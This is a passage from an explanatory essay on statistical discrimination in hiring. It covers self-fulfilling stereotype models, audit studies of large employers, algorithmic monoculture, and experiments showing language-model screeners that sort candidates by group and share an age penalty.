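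Because the groups have equal success rates, every strategy earns an average of 36 points out of 40, so a model that keeps choosing Tufa doctors after one success serves the employer as well as any other. The sorting harms the groups that get only the worse jobs. The main experiment therefore shows that models stop exploring early, but it does not show that they would miss better candidates.

In a separate test, Wu and colleagues examined whether GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash could learn real differences between groups. They gave each group a success rate of 90% in one type of job and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others, then asked the models which group was best at each type. The models were right 26.3% of the time after 40 rounds and 26.2% after 80, while guessing would score 25%. But the differences were too small to learn reliably in that many rounds. A player who tried every group equally often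 in every type of job would identify the best group only about a third of the time after 40 rounds and about 39% of the time after 80. The models learned less than they could have, but the shortfall is smaller than their scores alone suggest.

Models also sorted less when everyone had only a 10% chance of success, because they had fewer early successes to repeat. In a few cases, their choices were as mixed as random ones. GPT-4o sorted little at the 10% rate, but it sorted more when the researchers replaced that rate with its own estimates of how many people could succeed at each job, which ranged from 6% to 87%.

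Giving the models more information about individuals also helped. In a version about resettling refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education reduced the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42. This is consistent with Phelps's prediction that better individual information makes the group matter less, but the researchers had assigned these details at random, so the models may instead have begun to stereotype by age and education.

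The most effective remedy was to pay for variety. The researchers told the models that the mayor would add a bonus to each hire, equal to

1 ÷ (1 + number of earlier hires from that group for that type of job)

The first Tufa hired for a type of job would earn a full extra point, as much as a successful hire, and the second would earn half a point. With this bonus, almost all the models sorted the groups less than random choice would, though Gemini still sorted them considerably. Asking the models to be fair was less effective. The variety bonus shrinks with each hire, like the bonus for uncertainty, but it rewards variety even when the employer has nothing left to learn. It can therefore reduce the number of successful hires if the groups actually differ.

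Real screeners rarely get feedback like this. An employer may wait months to learn whether a hire worked out, and a language model that judges each application in a new conversation has no record of the earlier ones. The risk applies to systems that store outcomes and show them to the model before its next decision. Such systems become easier to build as models gain memory and work as agents. The models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Within every family, the newer models sorted more, so better reasoning alone seems unlikely to remove the problem.

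## Whether workers invest less when they are judged by group

Hiring more members of an underrated group can reveal a screener's mistake, provided their productivity stays the same. But people decide how much to train based partly on whether employers are likely to reward it. If a low estimate discourages a group from training, the estimate can become accurate. Group membership would then predict job outcomes (premise 1) because employers everywhere act as though it does (premise 3).

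Arrow showed how lower pay could lead workers who are judged by group to invest less. In *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes*, Coate and Loury assume instead that everyone in the same job earns the same, and that employers discriminate only in choosing who gets the better jobs. They considered this kind of discrimination harder to detect than unequal pay. It is also closer to hiring screens, which determine who gets through but not what they earn.

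### A belief that makes itself true

In this model, workers first decide whether to invest in becoming qualified, for example by studying harder at school or learning good work habits. How hard this is varies from person to person, but in the same way in both groups. Employers then see each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test, and decide whom to put in the better job. They can't see who invested.

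In one of Coate and Loury's examples, workers take a test and either pass, fail or get an unclear result. Suppose that 30% of qualified workers pass and the rest get an unclear result, while 80% of unqualified workers fail and the rest get an unclear result. Employers lose as much from a bad hire as they gain from a good one, so they hire anyone who is at least 50% likely to be qualified. Since only qualified workers pass and only unqualified workers fail, employers hire everyone who passes and nobody who fails. Their beliefs about a group affect only the people with unclear results.

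Suppose also that the job is worth $10,000 to a worker and the cost of becoming qualified is spread evenly from $2,000 to $12,000 in both groups. Workers invest if the cost is less than $10,000 times the increase in their chance of being hired from becoming qualified.

Employers think well of group A and hire its members when their results are unclear. A qualified member is then certain to get the job, while an unqualified one has a 20% chance. Investing raises the chance of being hired by 80 percentage points, which is worth $8,000, so 60% of the group invests. Out of every 100 members, 42 qualified and 8 unqualified people get an unclear result. Employers will find that 84% of these people are qualified, so they were right to hire them.

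Employers believe few members of group B are qualified, so they reject those with unclear results. A qualified member has only a 30% chance of being hired, and an unqualified one has none. Investing is therefore worth $3,000, and 10% of the group invests. Out of every 100 members, 7 qualified and 18 unqualified people get an unclear result. Only 28% of these 25 people are qualified, so the employers' decision to reject them was also right.

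| | Group A: employers hire unclear results | Group B: employers reject unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being hired if qualified | 100% | 30% |
| Chance of being hired if unqualified | 20% | 0% |
| Share of the group that invests | 60% | 10% |
| Share of unclear results from qualified workers | 84% | 28% |
| Share of the group hired | 68% | 3% |

The two groups start with the same costs. Half the members of each have costs between $3,000 and $8,000, and they invest only if they belong to group A.

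Both situations can last. Employers do best by hiring people with unclear results whenever they believe more than about 22% of the group is qualified. An employer who thinks the figure for group B is 15% instead of 10% will still reject its members with unclear results, so small errors in employers' beliefs don't end the stereotype. Employers also lose from it. If a qualified hire counts as +1 and an unqualified one as −1, they gain 52 from every 100 members of group A but only 3 from every 100 members of group B. Coate and Loury show that, in general, when several beliefs about a group can be self-confirming, workers and employers are both better off with the most favourable one.

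The exploration described in the previous section would not help here. A screener that tried out some members of group B with unclear results would find that 28% of them were qualified, as it had predicted. It could learn the difference between the groups without hiring anyone, because 18% of group A passes the test and only 3% of group B does. An auditor who compared the screener's predictions with actual performance would find nothing wrong. Yet members of group B are not inherently less capable.

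### Better and worse tests

With a perfect test, employers have no unclear results to interpret, so their beliefs about a group don't affect whom they hire. Investing raises a worker's chance of being hired from 0 to 1, and 80% of each group invests.

Even an imperfect test can rule out the bad outcome. Suppose a better test halves the share of unclear results, to 35% of qualified workers and 10% of unqualified ones. If employers still reject unclear results from group B, investing raises a member's chance of being hired by 0.65, and 45% of the group invests. Employers do better by hiring people with unclear results once 22% of the group invests, so they change their rule, and group B ends up investing as much as group A.

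A worse test can also make the groups equal, but by reducing investment in group A. Suppose that unqualified workers use AI to produce better applications, so that 60% of them get an unclear result instead of 20%. Even if employers hire everyone with an unclear result, investing raises a worker's chance of being hired by only 0.4, so 20% of workers invest. Fewer than a quarter of the unclear results then come from qualified workers, so employers stop hiring people with unclear results, and investment falls to 10% in both groups.

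In this example, employers can hold two identical groups to different standards only if the test is of middling quality. Echenique and Li found something similar for the cost of information. It is hard to say where real screeners fall in this range. The AI interviews described earlier seem to have improved tests, while AI-written proposals on Freelancer.com made them worse.

### One employer and all employers

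In Coate and Loury's model, an employer who understood this problem still couldn't fix it alone, because workers invest before they know which employer they will meet and so respond to the rule that most employers use.

Suppose there are 100 employers of equal size, and one of them starts hiring people from group B with unclear results. The average gain from investing rises from 0.3 to 0.305, and the share of group B that invests rises from 10% to 10.5%. About 71% of the employer's additional hires are unqualified, so it loses money and has good reason to go back to its old rule.

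If all 100 employers switch, the gain rises to 0.8 and 60% of group B invests, and every employer profits. It would be enough for about a quarter of them to switch first, because that would raise investment above 22%, and the others would then do better by switching too. But the first employers to switch would make bad hires until workers responded, which could take years if the investment is schooling.

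Premise 3 matters most here. A rule that one firm applies to a group has almost no effect on whether the group's members train, but a rule that most firms apply can determine whether they do. Cheap screening could spread either kind of rule.

Coate and Loury mention one case where a single employer can create the problem alone. Workers who want a promotion often have to invest inside the firm, by learning how it works and getting on with colleagues. An employer who believes that minority workers have less innate ability may promote fewer of them, and then find that they make less effort. But the employer could also test this belief by trying a different promotion standard, because its own workers would respond to the change.

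### Hiding the group

The simplest remedy is to treat workers with the same test result the same way, whatever their group. Both groups then have the same incentive to invest, invest at the same rate and deserve the same treatment. Coate and Loury set this remedy aside because a regulator could enforce it only by seeing everything the employer had relied on. That objection is weaker for AI hiring screens, which store their inputs and scores.

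A group-blind model might seem to achieve the same thing automatically. If the groups are equally large, 65% of all unclear results come from qualified people. A screener that can't tell the groups apart will therefore hire everyone with an unclear result, and group B will start to invest like group A. (If group B made up more than about three-quarters of applicants, the screener would reject all unclear results instead, and group A would sink to group B's level.)

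Proxies can undo this. In the earlier example, 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in one postcode. Of the people there with unclear results, 47% are qualified, just short of the 50% that employers require. Among people with unclear results elsewhere, 78% are qualified. A screener trained for accuracy without the group field will therefore accept unclear results from everywhere except that postcode. If workers respond to this, the postcode's residents will invest at a rate of 10%, whichever group they belong to, and everyone else at 60%. The screener will again be right, but its stereotype will now be about the neighbourhood instead of the group. Group B's overall investment rate rises only to 20%, while group A's falls to 50% because a fifth of its members live in that postcode.

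### When no single rule fits both groups

Coate and Loury assume that the test works equally well for everyone. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, drop that assumption. In their model, the employer trains a classifier on any number of features, workers respond to it, and the employer retrains it on the new population. A worker invests if

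value of the job × (chance of acceptance if qualified − chance if unqualified) > cost

In the example above, the difference in brackets was 0.8 for group A and 0.3 for group B. Liu and colleagues prove that if one rule classifies everyone perfectly, the market has only one equilibrium in which anybody invests, and both groups do equally well in it.

They then consider features that identify qualified people perfectly within each group, but by a different rule in each. For example, qualified members of group A might score between 50 and 100 on a test and unqualified ones between 0 and 50, while in group B the dividing line is 70 because its members can afford more coaching. Scores are spread evenly within each range. The job is still worth $10,000, and the cost of qualifying is now spread evenly between zero and $20,000, so half of each group would invest if being qualified decided whether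 they got the job.

| Pass mark | Share of group A that invests | Share of group B that invests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 for everyone | 50% | 36% |
| 70 for everyone | 30% | 50% |
| 50 for group A, 70 for group B | 50% | 50% |

With equally large groups, an employer restricted to one pass mark could settle on either 50 or 70, depending on where the market started. Workers respond to either mark in a way that gives the employer reason to keep it. A lenient mark can discourage a group from investing, just as a strict one can. At 70, group A invests less because 40% of its qualified members fail. At 50, group B invests less because two-sevenths of its unqualified members pass, which reduces the benefit of training.

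Liu and colleagues find that there is a more balanced equilibrium between the two, but that any small disturbance moves the market away from it. In a version of the model where a bad hire costs more than a good one brings in, the market may never settle. The employer adopts the rule that suits the group with fewer qualified members, that group invests more, the employer switches back, and the cycle repeats.

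Separate rules solve the problem here, but they created one in the three-result test. The difference is whether a test result means the same thing for both groups. When it does, separate standards can only reflect beliefs about the groups, and those beliefs can trap one group in low investment. When equally qualified people from the two groups produce different results, a single standard misjudges some of them. Real screeners probably face both situations at once, because the features they use are imperfect for everyone and more misleading for some groups than for others.

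To explore such mixed cases, Liu and colleagues ran simulations using the distributions of about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. They treated repaying a loan as the qualification and invented the costs of investing. With evenly spread costs, separate rules raised the final qualification rate of white and Asian borrowers and lowered that of Black and Hispanic borrowers, but by less than 3 percentage points. The effects were much larger when the costs allowed several equilibria. Separate rules could then leave a group far behind if its qualification rate started out too low or too high.

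Reducing a group's cost of investing was more reliable. They prove that it always creates an equilibrium with a higher qualification rate, even when the features are imperfect. However, the market may not reach that equilibrium. In one simulation, a very large subsidy for Black borrowers made the market cycle, which lowered their average qualification rate. Large subsidies for one group also sometimes reduced investment by other groups.

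### Rewarding what people control

In these models, training costs the same for each group. If it costs one group more, perhaps because its schools are worse, fewer of its members will invest even under equal treatment. An employer with accurate beliefs would then have a reason to judge workers by group even without a self-fulfilling belief.

*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) studies what a decision-maker should do in this situation. Its main example is a court that wants to minimise crime and must judge guilt from noisy evidence, but the paper notes that people could equally be choosing whether to acquire skills instead of whether to commit a crime. The groups differ in how attractive crime is compared with the alternatives, but the evidence depends only on what a person did, not on their group.

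They find that the court should require equally strong evidence to convict anyone, even though considering group membership would make its verdicts more accurate. People can't change their group, so a court that considers it weakens the link between what they do and what happens to them. When the same standard applies to everyone, innocent people from both groups are equally likely to be convicted, and guilty people from both groups are equally likely to go free.

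The same reasoning applies to hiring with the three-result test. Suppose training is now more expensive for group B, so that 20% of its members would invest if training raised their chance of being hired by 0.8, and 5% would if it raised that chance by 0.3. Even when employers hire people with unclear results, only 47% of the group B members with those results are qualified. An employer aiming for accuracy therefore rejects them, and investment falls to 5%.

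On the earlier scale, employers then gain 1.5 from every 100 members of group B. If they had all committed to hiring people with unclear results, they would have gained 4. But with 20% of the group qualified, any one employer could gain 6 by hiring only those who pass. Each is tempted to break the commitment, and if all do, investment collapses. The court in Jung and colleagues' model avoids this by setting one rule for everybody and announcing it in advance. The court also wants to change behaviour, whereas an employer wants good hires and gains little from a better-trained population that mostly works elsewhere.

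The result also complicates the test for discrimination described earlier, which compares marginal hires. Under the common rule, 84% of group A's hires with unclear results are qualified, compared with 47% of group B's, so the test would suggest favouritism towards group B. Jung and colleagues propose comparing error rates instead, which they consider easier because nobody has to identify the marginal cases. This is less of an advantage in hiring, because employers don't see how rejected applicants would have performed.

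Their conclusion needs further conditions if the evidence is noisier for one group, as it was in Aigner and Cain's model.

### Cashiers and their managers

Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested Coate and Loury's model in a laboratory, with a rule that required equal representation of the two groups. In theory, such a rule can either eliminate the stereotype or leave it in place. The experiment easily reproduced most features of the first outcome, but behaviour differed from the model's predictions for the second. This gives some reason to doubt that equilibria in which the stereotype persists are as durable as the model implies, although a laboratory game leaves out most of what makes training expensive.

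The best evidence from a real workplace concerns effort on the job. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) followed 204 new cashiers in 34 French supermarkets. A computer program set the cashiers' schedules, so they worked with different managers on different days and could not choose which. The researchers measured each manager's bias with an implicit association test, which records whether someone sorts words faster when North African names share a side of the screen with words such as "incompetent". Two-thirds of the managers showed moderate to severe bias.

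On days when their manager was more biased, cashiers with North African or sub-Saharan African names were absent more often, left earlier, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. The other cashiers didn't show the same decline, so the biased managers were not simply worse at their jobs. The researchers estimate that managers' bias cut the minority cashiers' pay by 2.5%, because these cashiers worked shorter hours on those days.

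Across all shifts, minority cashiers served about 2% more customers than other cashiers, a difference that could be due to chance. They served 9% more when they worked with unbiased managers. The average minority cashier was at the 53rd percentile of performance overall and at the 79th on days with unbiased managers.

Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably spoke to minority cashiers less, and that the cashiers made less effort as a result. They later surveyed former cashiers, and half of those they contacted replied. Minority workers were less likely to remember biased managers, and cashiers generally worked better under managers they remembered. Minority workers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse tasks, so dislike doesn't seem to explain the lower effort.

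The study shows that low expectations can lower performance, but through a different mechanism from Coate and Loury's. A cashier's skills don't change between Monday and Tuesday, so the day-to-day differences in performance can't come from decisions about training. The differences come from contact with a human manager, and a screener has no such contact with workers.

In the overall records, minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well, even though the minority cashiers would have done better under unbiased managers. Glover and colleagues suggest that the firm may have set a higher hiring standard for minorities to offset the performance they lost under biased managers. A screener trained on these records could learn to apply the same higher standard, and its predictions would be accurate as long as the managers' behavior didn't change.

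### Training for a screener nobody can see

None of these studies measures whether people train more or less because of how an algorithmic screener treats their group. Liu and colleagues simulated behaviour because they thought that getting suitable real-world data would require randomised trials. Researchers could, for example, introduce a screener in some local labour markets but not others, and compare how many people from each group enrolled in relevant courses. They would also have to follow people who never applied, since those who give up on an occupation don't appear in any employer's records.

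The effect could well be small. Workers in the models know exactly how much training improves their chances. Real applicants are usually rejected without a reason, so they can judge the value of training only from what happens to people like them, as Liu and colleagues assume. People also go to school for reasons other than passing a particular screen. The models fit best where a qualification is expensive and useful for only one occupation, and where nearly all employers in that occupation screen in the same way.

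Applicants who do respond may improve their applications instead of their skills. Liu and colleagues distinguish investing in a qualification from changing only the features that a classifier uses, as when someone takes coaching for a test without learning the subject. Counting better applications as investment would confuse the two, and AI writing tools have made it much easier to improve an application than to improve a skill.

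## When many employers use the same screener

Premise 3 is that cheap prediction makes statistical discrimination universal. Before language models, large American employers differed a great deal in how they treated Black applicants. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. They applied to up to 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county, so that one prejudiced manager could not determine a company's result. Each job received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name.

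Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average, but this gap varied across companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and his co-authors identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and they expect at most about one of the 23 to be a mistake. Most of the other companies seemed to discriminate only mildly, and the data are consistent with every company favouring white names at least slightly.

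Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gender gap varied even more between companies than the racial gap did.

The experiment measured unequal treatment, whatever the motive. But if every company had applied the same accurate group averages to similar jobs, the gaps would probably have been more similar across companies. Industry explained about half of the variation, and gaps were larger where jobs involved more contact with people, which fits Becker's idea that employers cater to prejudiced customers. The gaps hardly depended on which outside company ran an employer's hiring website, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms caused the differences. Racial gaps were also much smaller at companies that made their callbacks from a few central phone numbers. Centralized hiring therefore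 doesn't have to spread discrimination, and may reduce it.

### Why it helps when employers differ

Suppose an applicant from group B applies to ten employers that decide independently. Eight of them call back 24% of applicants from either group, and two never call back anyone from group B. The chance of hearing from nobody is 0.76⁸, or 11%. If the applicant learns which two to avoid and replaces them with two that call back 24% of group B, the chance falls to 6%, the same as for group A. Now suppose that all ten employers call back 19.2% of group B, which is the same average rate as before. The chance of hearing from nobody is then 12%, and the applicant can't lower it by choosing employers more carefully.

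Becker made this point about prejudice in 1957. The point holds only if applicants know which employers discriminate, and they rarely do. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) named 97 of the companies and graded each on its race and gender gaps.

An applicant has several chances if each employer gathers its own evidence, even if every employer discriminates in the same way. Suppose the earlier groups A and B, with mean productivities of 60 and 50, take a test with a reliability of 0.5. An employer who wants an expected productivity of at least 60 requires a score of 60 from group A and 70 from group B. Applicants with a true productivity of 65 pass 69% of the time if they are in group A and 31% if they are in group B. The table shows how often such applicants fail at all ten employers they apply to.

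| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Each employer gives its own test | Under 0.01% | 2.5% |
| All ten use the result of one test | 31% | 69% |

The employers discriminate statistically by the same amount in both rows. With separate tests, this discrimination raises a good applicant's risk of failing everywhere by 2.5 percentage points. With one shared result, it raises the risk by 38 points, because a single unlucky result makes the applicant fail at every employer.

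Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many employers rely on the same or similar screeners. *Systemic rejection* means that a person has been rejected from every position they applied to. Premise 3 is about the number of employers that use group averages, but the harm to an individual also depends on how much evidence those employers share.

### How a better screener can make hiring worse

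Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that even employers can lose when they all adopt a more accurate screener. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. They agree on what makes a good candidate but can't directly observe how good each candidate is. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm's. The two recruiters make independent mistakes, whereas the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

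Suppose two firms are hiring from three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. Mistakes follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
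|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.9 | 61.9 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then averages 61.9, less than the 62.1 they would get if both kept their recruiters. They do worse because both miss the best candidate when the algorithm ranks that person last, which happens 12.6% of the time. Two recruiters working separately leave the best candidate unhired only 11.6% of the time, although each is less accurate than the algorithm. The firms would do best in total if just one of them used the algorithm.

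Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof needs two conditions:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list must be better, on average, than the second choice on the same list. The firm that hires second then gains from having its own opinion.
- The firm that hires second must do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate competitor leaves better people behind.

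When both conditions hold, however accurate the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though it leaves them jointly worse off. The algorithm can't be too much more accurate, though, because the firms would be jointly better off sharing a nearly perfect ranking.

Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold with three candidates if each candidate's apparent quality equals their true quality plus normally distributed noise. But the first condition can fail with other kinds of noise. In the Plackett-Luce model, which is also standard, sharing a ranking makes no difference, so firms should use the most accurate ranking available.

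The losses in the worked examples are small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates, the firms lose about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could get.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that if no candidate has negative value, firms that each choose the best screener for themselves make hires worth at least half of the best achievable total, however many firms and screeners there are. The proof compares each firm's hire under the best arrangement with what happens when firms choose for themselves. Either other firms have already hired many of the candidates from the best arrangement, so the total can't be too low, or those candidates are still available, and a firm could hire someone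 at least as good by switching screeners.

This guarantee also requires that a screener be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Statistical discrimination can violate this condition. On the test with a reliability of 0.5, someone from group B with a true productivity of 62 gets an average prediction of 56, while someone from group A with a true productivity of 60 gets an average prediction of 60. The screener therefore usually ranks the better candidate lower. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens gradually as such reversals become more likely, and disappears if there is no limit on them.

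These results count only the value of the people hired. They don't count what an applicant loses by being rejected everywhere.

### One vendor's screeners at 156 employers

The most direct evidence on a shared screener comes from pymetrics, the vendor that assesses applicants with online games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records for December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

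Most clients had models trained on their own employees, but 42 models served positions at more than one company. Twelve of the games that fed the models were also the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Someone who played badly once could have those results count against them in applications for most of a year, as in the example with one shared test.

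In the pooled data, pymetrics seems to have succeeded in limiting racial differences. Its models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants is 90% of the white rate, well above the four-fifths threshold in US guidance on adverse impact. The vendor's own researchers had published similar results.

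But pooling can hide large differences. If a screener recommends 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants for one position, and the reverse for another of the same size, the pooled rates are both 60%. US guidance applies to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the analysis by position. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

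| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if rates there had matched the most selected group's | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Comparing each group with whichever group did best in a position exaggerates some gaps, because the top group was sometimes lucky. But the same method found adverse impact against Hispanic applicants, who were about as numerous as Black applicants, in only 0.8% of positions. Luck therefore can't explain most of the result for Black applicants.

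These figures only partly support the idea that a shared vendor makes discrimination universal. Nearly nine in ten of the positions tested showed no adverse impact against Black applicants by this measure, but the rest were popular enough to affect almost a third of the Black applicants. One vendor's results varied widely between jobs, presumably because it trained its models on different employees.

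### Rejected by every position

To see whether the same people kept failing, Bommasani and colleagues compared the number of systemic rejections with a baseline, the number expected if each position kept its own rejection rate but its decisions were unrelated to the applicant's results elsewhere. For example, if four positions each reject half of their applicants, the baseline for people who apply to all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

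Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% failed at all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten failed at all ten. Systemic rejections exceeded the baseline at every number of applications. But 84% of people in the data applied to only one pymetrics position, and only 522 applied to exactly ten, so the 4% is about 20 people.

The shared vendor may not be the cause of an excess over this baseline, because some applicants are stronger than others. Suppose that half of all applicants pass 80% of screens and the other half pass 20%. Even if the employers screen independently, 21% of applicants will fail at all of four positions and 5.4% at all of ten, compared with baselines of 6% and 0.1%. People also stop applying once they find a job, so those who applied many times probably include a larger share who had failed repeatedly.

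For a comparison without a shared vendor, the researchers reanalysed data from Kline and colleagues' experiment, treating applications with the same name and other key details as one applicant. Systemic rejections closely matched the baseline. With two applications, for instance, employers ignored both 58.2% of the time, compared with an expected 57.7%. The researchers concluded that the excess may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening. But Kline and colleagues had designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. With no strong or weak candidates, one would expect results close to independence whether or not real applicants at those companies face systemic rejection.

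Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether applying more widely would help. Pymetrics reran its models on a random sample of past applicants, which produced results for 939 people on 495 models. Each person would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models.

People don't apply for every kind of job, so the researchers next limited each person to models they had faced and models that shared at least one applicant with those, an average of 145 models per person. They then drew random sets of positions from each person's list. It took 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if rejections were independent. This simulation avoids the problem of people who stop applying, but real differences in ability could still explain part of the gap between 25 and 10. Also, a recommendation only sends an applicant on to a recruiter, who may still reject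 them.

The study can't determine whether any of this was statistical discrimination, because Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how anyone performed in a job. A lower recommendation rate for Black applicants could reflect a real difference in the skills a job needs, which the model picked up directly or through proxies. It could equally come from games that understate what Black applicants can do, or from a client's choice of mostly white employees as examples. Only performance data for workers with the same score could distinguish these explanations.

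About 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers think their figures understate the problem, partly because they had to leave out positions where too few applicants reported it. But those who report their race may differ from those who don't. The study also did not randomly assign employers to use pymetrics or have any other causal design, so it can't show how the same applicants would have fared with human recruiters or another vendor.

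### Ten language models with the same age penalty

Employers may make similar decisions even if they buy screeners from different companies. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which is that systems built from the same data or models tend to fail the same people. Language models are an obvious case because developers train them on much of the same text.

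*Monocultural Biases* tests this on ten fairly small open models from ten developers, each in a base and a post-trained version. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona used data on real vacancies and careers to create pairs of candidates for 76 occupations. They gave one candidate in each pair eight identities, combining a Black or white name, a male or female name, and a graduation year that suggested an age below 35 or above 45. Each model chose between the two candidates 20 times per identity, with the order reversed half the time.

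Post-training lowered older candidates' chance of being chosen by 3.6 percentage points on average. The chance fell in eight of the ten models, and after post-training all ten favoured younger candidates, by about 1 to 13 points. The effects of race and sex were mostly small and favoured Black and female candidates, as in many of the audits of single models.

Among the Fortune 500 companies, by comparison, a graduation date that implied an age over 40 lowered the contact rate by 0.6 points on average, and the penalty varied between companies by more than that. The two experiments differ too much to compare the sizes of their penalties. But an older applicant might find a company that doesn't penalize age, while all ten models did to some degree.

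The developer of one model, Olmo 3, has released versions from several stages of post-training. Its age penalty rose from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and barely changed afterwards. The same stage produced the largest improvement in how well the model matched candidates' skills and job titles to the vacancy.

The age penalty could be statistical discrimination. Two candidates with the same job title who graduated 20 years apart have had different careers, and a model might infer that the older one has progressed slowly. It might equally be repeating a stereotype from its training data. As with the other audits, the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

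### Agreement about merit and agreement about groups

The ten models also agreed with each other much more after post-training. That is no bad thing if they agree because they have all become better at recognising good candidates. Bone and his co-authors therefore measured two kinds of agreement:

- To measure agreement about groups, they looked at how each model's choices changed when only the candidate's identity changed, and compared these changes between models. The average correlation rose by 0.09 after post-training.
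- To measure agreement about everything else, they averaged each candidate's results over all eight identities, which removes the effect of identity, and compared the averages between models. This correlation rose by 0.38.

Most of the new agreement therefore had nothing to do with race, sex or age. Some of it probably reflects merit. Candidates' fit with the vacancy, measured by job title, degree and skills, explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% after post-training. The share explained by race, sex and age stayed at about 1.5%.

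The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more often.

| Share of candidates excluded | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded of the eight identities | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded of the eight identities | 8.3% | 21.7% |

The rise from 5.6% to 17.3% is not necessarily harmful. All ten models compared the same two people for the same job, so if every model always recognised the better candidate, they would exclude half of all candidates, compared with about 1% if their preferences were independent and random. The overall rate also depends heavily on the method. When models rated one candidate at a time, the rates for the eight identities were between 47% and 55% after post-training.

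The differences between identities are better evidence of a shared bias, because each identity has the same qualifications. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones. A modest average penalty can have this effect because almost every model applies it to the same people, so those who were already close to losing lose with every model.

Models can also share mistakes that have nothing to do with these groups, so their agreement about everything else may not reflect merit. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. On one public leaderboard covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. On another, covering 349 models, they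 did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. An employer who switches to a better model may therefore end up with a screener whose remaining mistakes are more similar to those of other employers' screeners.

Kim and his co-authors found the same pattern when 20 models rated CVs against job descriptions. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and a person's, and these errors were strongly correlated between models. This evidence is weaker than the multiple-choice results because if the person misjudges a CV and two models judge it correctly, both models are counted as making the same error. This makes the models' mistakes look more alike than they are.

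### What applicants gain from a shared screener

Kim and colleagues then simulated a labour market using these ratings. At first, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. With 20 firms that each picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. The figure would have been 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, and 75% if they had all used one model. Some applicants were a poor fit for the job, so some systemic rejection would be reasonable.

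Counting interviews is not enough, however, because each person can take only one job. When the strongest applicants accept an offer, the other firms move down their lists. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a second simulation with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one job to fill. The number of jobs stays the same whichever screeners the firms use, so a shared screener changes who gets hired and by which firm.

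Those who were hired tended to get jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model. To see why, suppose there are two firms with one job each and many applicants, who are evenly split over which firm they prefer. If the firms share a ranking, the top applicant gets both offers and takes the job they prefer. The second applicant gets the other job, which is their favourite half of the time, so on average 75% of those hired get their first choice. If the firms rank independently, they will usually make offers to two different people. Each then has only one offer, so only about 50% get the firm they prefer.

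With a shared model, people who couldn't send many applications also fell less far behind, because extra applications help less when every firm judges applicants the same way. Someone who applied to all 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one when firms used independent random rankings, but only about twice as likely when they all used a single model.

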